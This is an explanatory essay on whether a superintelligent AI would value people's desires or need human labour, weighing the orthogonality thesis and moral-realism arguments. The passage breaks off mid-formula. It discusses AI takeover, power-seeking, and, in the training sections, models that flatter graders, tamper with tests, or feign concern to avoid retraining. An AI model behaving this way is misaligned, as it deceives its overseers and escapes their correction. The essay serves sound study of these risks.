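# Whether a superintelligence would care what people want, and whether it would use them as labour

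## The two questions and the terms they need

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have given two main reasons why a machine far more capable than people might let them live, or even look after them. It might value people or what they want, or it might need them to do something it cannot do for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a race to build such machines would end in human extinction, treat these as the only two reasons that count. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they respond to readers who point out that the car did not wipe out the horse. A few horses stayed useful, they write, and people kept others because they liked them. To survive a superintelligent AI, people would have to stay useful to it or have it care about them. Yudkowsky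 and Soares expect neither, because they think the AI would find better uses for the matter and energy in human bodies, and that an AI built in a hurry is unlikely to care about people even a little.

That combines three claims, and each could be false independently of the others. People might survive for reasons other than these two, such as the AI lacking the power to remove them or other AIs protecting them. People might stay useful for longer than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. And an AI might turn out to care, whether slightly or a great deal. Testing these claims requires defining some terms first, because "care", "need" and "what people want" can each mean several things.

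### Intelligence, goals and control

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best people at practically every cognitive task. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A system that beat the best biologists at biology, the best negotiators at bargaining and the best programmers at writing code would be a fair candidate. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) observe in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with highly capable AI, that most accounts describe superintelligence only informally. The definition covers only cognitive ability, so a superintelligence in a data centre could design a better water pump than any engineer and still have no means of carrying one up a flight of stairs. This is why the question arises of whether it would need people as labour.

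A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He uses the example to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Such an AI would not value survival for its own sake, but survival would be an instrumental goal because the AI could not count the sand if it were switched off.

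The distinction between final and instrumental goals matters here because final goals tend to last longer. An agent drops an instrumental goal when it learns of a better means, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to do this routinely. But an agent has reason to protect its final goals, because a future self with different goals would not work towards the current ones. An AI that wants people alive for their own sake will therefore tend to resist changes that would make it stop wanting this, while one that wants them alive for their work will lose interest once something else does the work better.

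A misaligned AI is one whose final goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. For instance, developers might train an assistant to tell users the truth but end up with one that wants approval and flatters users when the truth is unwelcome. Because developers' intentions may not be kind, a misaligned AI could still care about people, and an AI built to serve a dictator would be aligned if it did so faithfully. Misalignment causes concern mainly because of its possible consequences. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that if agents much more intelligent than people had problematic objectives, they would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over people.

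An AI takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain control over the world that people can no longer undo. For example, AI systems would have taken over if they ran the world's power grids, banks and armed drones, refused to hand them back, and nobody could make them obey. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses the term only when AI systems actively seize power. This excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, or where the world slowly grows too complex for anyone to steer. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, and he thinks the case that AI will gain the extreme power required for the worst outcomes is speculative. Even after a complete takeover, what happened to people would depend heavily on whether the AI cared about them or needed them.

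### What it would mean to prioritise human desires

Someone who says that a superintelligence would prioritise human desires may mean only that it would give them some weight. Such an AI ranks outcomes by something like wH + (1 − w)G, where H is how far people get what they want, G is how far the AI achieves its other goals, such as computing digits of pi, and w is above zero but may be tiny. It would give up some digits to keep people fed, but would let them starve if that gained it enough digits.

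Or the speaker may mean that the AI puts human desires before everything else. It then compares outcomes by H and uses G only to break ties, so it computes digits with whatever people have no use for. On the most demanding reading, the AI has no other aim, so it ranks outcomes by H alone and pursues anything else only as a means to H. The family of "friendly AI" designs that Yudkowsky proposed roughly fits this reading, though it aims at people's benefit rather than their desires. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that benefiting people is the overarching value from which such a system derives all its others.

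An AI that puts human desires first would act differently from one that has no other aim only if people's wants have a limit. If one more computer or one more star can always give somebody slightly more of what they want, ties never arise and the AI never acts on its interest in pi. The difference between giving human desires some weight and putting them first is much greater, and an argument can confuse the two without anyone noticing. Evidence that an AI gives people's wishes some weight is not evidence that it would put them first, and showing that it would not put them first does not show that it would spare them nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that human desires would get even a tiny w. An AI that granted wishes only because contented people work harder would not prioritise human desires in any of these senses, since w would be zero and H would enter its plans only as a means to G.

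"Human desires" is also ambiguous. Here it means what people actually want, which can differ from their welfare (what is good for them) and from what they would want if they knew the facts and had time to think. For example, a seventy-year-old composer who drinks and has a weak heart might want a bottle of whisky this evening. An AI that served her desires would bring it. An AI that served her welfare, taken as health and length of life, would book her into a quiet hospital ward and keep her from working. But if she were sober, knew her prognosis and had a week to consider it, she would give up drink and go home to finish her opera, knowing that the effort would probably shorten her life by some years. An AI that followed these considered wishes would get rid of the whisky and help her work.

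Things could go badly wrong if a very powerful system pursued any of these targets. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a machine programmed to maximise the satisfaction of preferences might modify people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. On welfare, they cite Yudkowsky's warning that an AI that left novelty out of its idea of a good life might fill a solar system with minds that endlessly repeated one highly satisfying experience. Considered wishes seem to avoid both outcomes, but they require guesswork. The AI has to work out what the composer would say if she were sober, and she cannot check its answer tonight. Writers who speak of "human values" may have any of these targets in mind. Strictly speaking, whether a superintelligence would care what people want is a question about their present preferences, such as the composer's wish for whisky.

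### Caring without needing, and needing without caring

In this report, an AI cares about people if their lives or desires have some weight among its final goals. It needs them if they can do something it wants done that it couldn't get done equally well without them. Whether an AI cares about people doesn't determine whether it needs them, so all four combinations are possible.

An AI might both care about people and need them, if it wants them to do well and runs on electricity from power stations they maintain. With robots for every job, it might care about people without needing them, much as some owners keep a horse they will never put to work. An AI might also need people without caring about them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people wearing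 head cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. The AI would not have to care about these people. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, but he thinks it is possible in theory. An AI might also neither care about people nor need them. Bostrom's sand-counter would be an example once it became self-sufficient, Cotra's term in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) for AI systems that could keep multiplying if every person died.

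Yudkowsky and Soares predict this last combination, in which the AI neither cares what people want nor needs their labour. An AI that needed human labour but didn't care what people want could reach this point without any change in its goals, if better robots could do the work instead.

An AI could need people without valuing them for their own sake, as builders need copper. Nor would needing people guarantee that it treated them well. An AI that depended on human labour would have reason to keep its workers alive, fed and fit to work, and perhaps to keep them content if discontent slowed them down. That might amount to little, as Bales's distinctions between forms of disempowerment help to show. People suffer domination when others hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence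 over the course of civilisation. A workforce under an AI's orders could suffer domination and disenfranchisement in full even if the AI supplied every meal. It might partly escape incapacitation, since food and shelter are part of a flourishing life, but so are friendships and a purpose of one's own, and the AI would have reason to protect those only as far as they helped the work. Taking instructions is not by itself ill treatment. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. That example does not cover a workforce that could not refuse.

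In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy and free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This combines two claims. The first is that problems seldom require people at all. Their examples come largely from cognitive work, such as their point that a person teamed with a chess program plays worse than the program alone, so they provide little evidence about physical work. The second is that problems that do require people seldom require them to be happy or free, which is a concern however slowly robots improve.

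Needing people's cooperation might lead an AI to something closer to care. Bostrom lists exceptions to the rule that agents guard their final goals, and one is an agent that cannot get good bargains because nobody trusts it. Such an agent might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify that it has done so. An AI that needed people's cooperation might have reason to do the same, but only if people could inspect its goals and were free to turn it down. An AI that could compel or deceive them would have no need to change its goals.

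### "They will need us": Butler, Čapek and Sotala

The argument from need dates back to at least June 1863, when Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius" and sent to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler predicted that machines would succeed mankind as the dominant power on earth. He added that they would probably treat people kindly, though his tone makes it hard to tell how far he was joking. He reasoned that machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all help them reproduce, so they would look after people as people look after horses and dogs.

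The comparison supports less than Butler claims. Farmers look after sheep in whatever ways are profitable, and then slaughter them. Butler saw this difficulty and answered that machines cannot eat people and that meat-eating has, on balance, made animals happier. Yet in the same letter he complains that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them", and he ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed. He also saw that machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, which he thought remote but possible, because people would want it and work towards it.

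Karel Čapek took up the same dependence in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play of 1920 that introduced the word "robot". His robots are artificial workers who rise up and kill everyone except a builder named Alquist. Their leader, Radius, spares him because "He works with his hands like the Robots", and at once orders him to build for them and serve them. Alquist has just asked them to kill him. His usefulness saves his life, and it takes away every choice about that life, including the choice to end it. (The lines come from Paul Selver's English version, which, according to the online guide *RUR*, merges two robot characters and softens the ending.)

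In the epilogue the robots discover that they cannot make more robots. One of the human characters had burnt the formula, the people who might have worked it out again are dead, and within twenty years no robot will be left. When Alquist asks why they destroyed mankind, Radius answers that they "had learnt everything and could do everything". The robots did need people, but they found out too late for that to protect anyone. Čapek's plot depends on a point that Butler's letter passes over, that people are safe only while the machines believe they need them. A superintelligence should be less likely than Čapek's robots to overlook such a need, but a weaker AI, or one that had to act before it was ready, might well do so.

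Kaj Sotala labelled this argument "They Will Need Us" in 2012, while gathering material for the survey he later published with Yampolskiy. The claim is that AI poses no great risk because it will always need something that people have and will therefore preserve them. Sotala had found only two sources for it, one of them Butler's letter, and asked for more examples. He distinguished it from the economic argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something essentially irreplaceable if it destroyed people.

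Few of the suggestions he received came near that standard. One was that a superintelligence would keep people to study them, since human history might help it predict what aliens are like. Critics replied that this would not guarantee people long or good lives, and that one generation of living people might supply all the data it wanted. Another correspondent passed on the novelist Vernor Vinge's remark that people are a kind of backup system, because they would eventually rebuild the machines if all of them vanished. The survey that Sotala and Yampolskiy eventually published lists reasons for doing nothing about the risk, but the category has no heading among them.

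Human labour is hard to classify in Sotala's scheme. An AI without robots could in principle replace every worker with a machine, so workers are not irreplaceable in his sense. But it would first have to build the machines, and until then it would need people to dig ore, lay cables and carry pumps.

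## Whether greater intelligence would bring concern for people

Once an AI had machines to dig its ore and lay its cables, people could no longer count on it needing them, and their fate would depend largely on whether it cared about them. Some hope that intelligence would bring care, because a machine that could outthink every human philosopher would see that people matter and treat them accordingly. The standard reply to this argument is the orthogonality thesis.

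Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By "intelligence" he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a system with very low intelligence might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so. Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted. The remaining goals include both counting sand and human flourishing, so the thesis also implies that a superintelligence could care about people.

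### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

Writers use the thesis to support three claims. The weakest is that a superintelligence with no concern for people is possible. A stronger claim is that such a mind would be no harder to build than a caring one, because indifference to people need not make a mind more complicated or less capable. The strongest is that people are likely to build one. This last claim doesn't follow from the other two, just as being able to build an elephant-shaped house, perhaps for no more than the price of an ordinary one, doesn't make builders likely to do so.

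Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but he warns in a footnote that giving it a particular one may still be hard in practice. He also remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this is an engineering claim that doesn't follow from his thesis. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky adds a strong form of the thesis, that an agent pursuing a goal need be no more complicated, inefficient or muddled than the goal itself requires. Even the strong form is only about which designs are possible. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of his book with Soares, accepts that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

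Different arguments about risk need different versions of the orthogonality thesis. To warn developers that they cannot rely on intelligence to make a system kind, it is enough to show that a system could be intelligent without being kind. Armstrong thinks this warning is the main use of the thesis for people who design AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that if most possible goals would give an agent a reason to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new agent will not seek it.

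The fear that an uncaring AI would outwit people, or outcompete AIs that do care, also depends on the bolder claim that indifference brings no mental handicap, since such a handicap would give kinder minds an advantage. The prediction that AI will probably kill everyone further assumes that people are likely to build an uncaring superintelligence, which depends on the goals that training produces.

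Evidence from existing systems bears mostly on that last claim. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the behaviour of robots, presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It argues that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, and so are unlikely to turn the world into paperclips. That may well be true, but a defender of the thesis can accept it and still hold that the paperclip scenario is possible.

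### Why goals and intelligence might come apart

The oldest support for the thesis comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A reader's comment on *What might superintelligences value?*, an Oxford University Press blog essay, gives an example. Someone who wants a glass of gin will stop wanting to drink it if she learns that the glass contains petrol. The new fact changes what she does because she wanted gin all along. If Hume was right, a sand-counting AI could learn everything about human suffering and carry on counting, unless it already had a desire to which those facts were relevant.

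Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing like a belief or a desire, though the AI still steered the world towards a goal.

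Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom accepts that for the sake of argument. The man could still be very good at arranging for his operations to fall on Tuesdays, and an AI's power would come from that kind of skill.

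Armstrong tries to show how agents with strange goals could be built. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. AIXI maximises whatever reward signal its user gives it, so in theory it could pursue almost any goal. He then imagines giving a goal G to a being with AIXI's impossible resources and asking it to design a smaller agent that could exist in the real world. If it succeeded, an efficient real agent with goal G would be possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must hold that both this designer and a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem would fail.

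This argument makes the denial look less plausible, but it doesn't refute it. A critic who thinks that G is incompatible with high intelligence will reply that the designer would fail. Armstrong accepts that his case makes the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but doesn't prove it. Another of his constructions is harder to dismiss. Suppose somebody builds an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers factual questions. A far less capable AI with goal G could ask it what would follow from each available action, then take the action that served G best. Together they would pursue G with superhuman foresight. To rule this out, a critic would have to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why it would stop working when the questioner had bad aims.

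In Yudkowsky's main argument, aliens credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out that they should build factories, secure supplies of steel and keep themselves fed. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them just as well. *Orthogonality* makes the same point with tiny titanium cubes. A parent who sells cubes to feed a family doesn't stop because cubes are boring, and another mind could act directly on the parent's calculations without needing the parent's motive.

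But the parent makes cubes for the sake of the family, and that reason survives reflection. The comparison shows that wanting cubes for their own sake need not make a mind worse at producing them, but it doesn't show whether the want would last once the mind examined it. Yudkowsky sees this, and says that his strong form would be false if a paperclip-lover needed a mental defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless. He expects no such defect to be necessary, since agents tend to guard their final goals. He suggests that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, and that a paperclip-lover would likewise refuse to become kind.

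Yudkowsky, who is unsure he has the wording right, also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has a reservation about the orthogonality thesis. Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable when powerful AI systems reflect on themselves. Concern for people might not be one of those goals, so the thesis could fail in a way that left people worse off.

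### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Some philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, but deny that it supports the usual fears about AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. They object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first refers to general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. The second refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given.

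Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. An adult who plays chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program that only searches for good moves threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the game. To become dangerous, it would have to think about its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do that would not also question its goal. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Writers on risk suppose that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

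The best reply is that a superintelligence could consider a moral claim without accepting it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is all that either premise needs. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. But if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise for its own sake is no better than breaking it, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to mistakenly think otherwise.

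A paperclip-maximiser deciding whether to adopt another goal, such as preserving ecosystems, would also judge the change by its effect on the number of paperclips, so it should usually keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes the general point that a superintelligence may be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them.

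This answers the charge that the argument relies on two senses of one word, but it doesn't show that final goals never change. Müller and Cannon can point out that people revise theirs. Häggström suggests that people do so because they have no clear view of what they ultimately want. Dung adds that nobody revises the drive to eat or breathe. However, an AI with goals as muddled as a person's might revise them too, so the reply works best for a machine with a single definite goal.

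Another objection is that having some values is part of being intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to ordinary evidence may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. On his view, a superintelligence without moral abilities is possible but unlikely.

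Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is not the same as wanting to be moral. To undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that some problem-solving abilities require particular goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, suggests that they don't, since the same methods can train a system to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of trying to win the game. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce competence at complex tasks in the real world. Even if broad competence did require certain values, those values might have nothing to do with people. For example, an AI that needed to survive might have a reason to learn about power stations, just as an animal has a reason to learn about food and predators.

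### From moral truth to a motive

Häggström's reply assumes that "better" has no meaning apart from the agent's own goals. If there are moral truths that bind every rational mind, that assumption fails, and so might his conclusion. But to get from moral truth to an AI that serves human desires, one has to accept five premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
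2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would give it a motive to act on them.
4. That motive would outweigh its other goals.
5. What is right includes giving people what they want.

Häggström calls the combination of the first four the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

Philosophers have long disputed moral realism, the belief that there are moral truths, but opinion is favourable enough that this premise should not be treated as a fringe view. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, against about 26 per cent for anti-realism. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability of realism at about 85 per cent in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

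Bentham's Bulldog argues that a superintelligence would discover moral truths as it discovers other truths. On this view, an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and would hardly fail to see that there are no married bachelors, so there is no reason to expect it to fail at ethics. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar comparison and concludes that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about values.

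This comparison has two difficulties. Mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a proof, whereas a person can hold cruel values without contradicting herself, and more careful reasoning may only make her cruelty more consistent. Bostrom also suggests that a mind might plan flawlessly yet lack a faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. On the other side, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that current language models show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. That suggests a machine can learn what people consider right. It doesn't settle whether a machine could find moral truths that people have missed, but a being that surpassed every human philosopher would be better placed than anyone to do so.

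The argument is more vulnerable when it moves from knowledge to motive. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motive (or, on some versions, a reason) to do it. About 41 per cent of specialists favour internalism and 45 per cent oppose it. Dung argues that even a strong version of internalism would not make an AI behave well. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making genuine moral judgements when she uses words like "ought". In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, even if internalism is true. Internalists would conclude that it had not really judged killing to be wrong.

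Internalism would make an AI safe only if it were a prediction that anything intelligent enough to work out what is right will be moved by it. Yudkowsky calls this "universalist moral internalism", and he knows of nobody who has studied the arguments closely and still defends it. Bentham's Bulldog defends something close to it in a post about a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The post argues that if the man became fully rational, he would start to care about that pain, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference. It argues that a sufficiently rational AI would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

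An obvious objection is that some clever people are psychopaths. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that lectures on ethics do nothing for a listener who is moved by neither morality nor empathy. Bentham's Bulldog answers that clever people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, and nobody infers from this that perfect reasoning could not settle the question. This is a fair point, since psychopaths show only that considerable intelligence can exist without moral concern, not what far greater intelligence would do. But the answer assumes that a superintelligence would be rational in Parfit's demanding sense, in which some desires are mistakes. Bostrom's thesis concerns only skill at planning and prediction, and an AI could take over the world with that skill alone.

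According to Oxford University Press, Kantians believe that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so rational beings will come to want the same things as they learn more. The essay suggests that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal, and that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that transformed what they wanted. The reader who gave the gin example objects that this isn't Kant. Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and prescribes no particular end, and he thought people show the most moral worth when they do right while still wanting to do wrong. On that reading, reason would limit what an AI did without necessarily changing what it wanted.

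Armstrong mentions a later argument of this type by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which the computer scientist András Kornai has proposed as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. Gewirth argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since it claims this right because it is an agent, it must grant the same right to all other agents to be consistent. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip-maximiser needs electricity and freedom from interference, but it can try to secure both without thinking that anyone owes them to it.

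Even if moral knowledge gave an AI some motive to act morally, its other motives might be stronger. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override this motivation. *Against Coercion* concedes that agents can break moral laws, although they cannot break physical ones. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people have reasoned their way past some of the instincts that evolution gave them, and expects a fully rational AI to be free of weakness of will. But an agent without weakness of will reliably acts on its strongest motive, and it is disputed whether that would be the moral one.

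### Whether a moral AI would give people what they want

Even an AI that knew what was right and always did it might replace people with happier beings. Suppose the resources that keep eight billion people alive, at an average happiness of 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, could instead support eighty billion digital minds at an average of 9. Total happiness would rise from 48 billion to 720 billion. If morality consists in maximising total happiness, the AI ought to replace the people. It would count the happiness in their lives, but give no separate weight to their wish to go on living.

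Häggström finds the extreme version of this case in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. If maximising pleasure were the true morality, a superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Nobody would survive, because human brains are far from that arrangement.

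Many philosophers would object that this moral theory is false. If people have a right not to be killed, a moral AI would respect that right. But then its treatment of people depends on which moral theory is true, and a theory that forbids killing people need not require the AI to do what they want. An AI that respected the rights of the composer who wants a bottle of whisky might leave her free to buy one without ever fetching it for her.

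Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people might lose out, and argues that if it were objectively good for an AI to kill everyone, people ought not to try to prevent it. Dung similarly says that if an AI caused human extinction because extinction was morally good, people probably ought not to resist. Both may be right about whether the outcome would be good, but they concede that a perfectly moral superintelligence might not give people what they want.

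Bostrom suggests a compromise that would turn almost all of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium (matter arranged to maximise pleasure) and leave people a preserve such as the Milky Way. But an AI bound to maximise pleasure would have no reason to leave out even one galaxy. Häggström explains that people might be able to impose this compromise only if the AI's designers could choose its goals, rather than morality already dictating them.

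The Kantian route leads to a similar worry. An essay published by Oxford University Press warns that superintelligences might converge on values that make people irrelevant, or discover a God who has no interest in people. It argues that an AI could be reliably friendly only if it understood from the inside what it is like to have goals and experiences, which would make it a rational agent. If rational agents converge on values of their own, an AI designed to be friendly might eventually decide that people do not matter, in which case its designers might have done better not to try to make it friendly.

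Bentham's Bulldog is a convinced realist but still gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true. Someone who gave each of the argument's five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent. If the argument fails, an AI might still care about people because its developers made it care.

There may also be a middle case between goals that vary freely and goals that converge on a single morality. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, describes an AI's final goal as changing while the AI reflects. The orthogonality thesis implies that the AI could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that it could settle on only one. If there were a handful of goals it could settle on, some good for people and some terrible, the outcome would depend on the AI's initial goals.

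## Whether training gives an AI goals that concern people

Under today's methods, an AI's initial goals come from its training. A goal here means only something the AI steers towards across many situations. No developer writes concern for people into a model as an explicit rule, and nobody can yet reliably identify a model's goals from its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers instead infer the goals by observing what the trained model does. This inference is risky, because training can teach a model what people want without giving it the goal of satisfying those wants.

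Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference in *Orthogonality* with a dialogue between two alien birds, whose species feels that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. One bird explains that a visitor from elsewhere could learn to tell which jokes are funny without enjoying them.

A confidence trickster has to know what his victim wants at least as well as her friends do. So when a model correctly predicts that the composer with the weak heart will ask for whisky, it shows only knowledge of her wishes, not concern for them. Better evidence of concern would come from cases where the model can serve the composer's wishes only by giving up something else it has learned to pursue.

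### How a model gets its dispositions

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. At each point in a passage, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the passage is "She was crying, so he put his arm around her" and the model gave "arm" a probability of 0.2, the penalty for that word is about 1.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, a procedure called gradient descent, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. To predict well, the model has to learn how people comfort, cheat and threaten one another, since people write about all of these. At this stage it can continue a saint's letter or a murderer's confession, and it has no settled character of its own.

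Developers next train the model towards a character they have described, typically an assistant that is honest, helpful and unwilling to do serious harm. They give it sample conversations to imitate. Then people, or other models working from written principles, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, a more recent open pipeline.

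Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks, though in practice they mix and repeat these stages. For example, the model tries to fix a faulty program, and a checker runs tests on the result. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that passed, whether it worked out what the user needed or tampered with the tests without anybody noticing.

### Care, substitutes for care, and unrelated goals

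All of this training acts on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that has told thousands of people the truth about their business plans might have the goal of helping them prosper, or of getting high marks from graders who value honesty. It might also have a goal unrelated to people and answer truthfully to avoid being retrained. Graders who see only the answers cannot tell which goal a model has, but models with different goals would behave differently once they could fool the graders or no longer had to satisfy them.

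Those who expect real and lasting concern can point to what the model learns before its character training. Human writing includes the idea of a decent person and many examples of how such people act in situations no developer thought of. Character training therefore has to pick out one of the many patterns the model already has, rather than build concern from nothing. Being decent may also be easier to learn than pretending to be, because a pretender needs all the decent person's habits plus a hidden reason for following them. However, the same writing is also full of flatterers and swindlers, and later training on tasks may favour their behaviour.

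One argument that training produces substitute goals, such as wanting approval instead of caring about users, is that graders make mistakes. Suppose they prefer a flattering falsehood in 2 of every 100 cases. A model that cares about users tells the truth every time and loses marks in those two cases, while a model that wants approval flatters in those two and loses none. Each such mistake therefore pushes training slightly towards the wish for approval. Training likewise favours wanting to pass tests wherever a model can pass them without doing the job. This pressure is limited because training can only strengthen what a model at least occasionally does. If early training left a model with no tendency to flatter, it would never receive the reward for flattery.

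Yudkowsky and Soares go further, and argue that the only preferences gradient descent makes disproportionately easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". One argument for this is that many goals would fit any record of good behaviour. Concern for people is one, but so is any goal that an AI could best serve during training by acting as though it were concerned. Evolution gives some support, since it selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced creatures who want sex and sugar and have invented contraception and sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares also have one of their birds say that love and friendship might well arise in other evolved species, but that she is less hopeful about a machine because building one is so unlike evolution.

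Counting the goals that fit a model's training record doesn't show which of them training is likely to produce. Evolution couldn't show our ancestors what caring about descendants looks like, whereas developers start with a model that has already learned about a wide range of human motives. That makes wholly alien goals less likely at the outset than the comparison with evolution suggests. It offers less protection later, when much of the model's training rewards it for results.

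### What models choose when they have to choose

One way to find out what a model values is to make it choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

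They then looked for a scale of values that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

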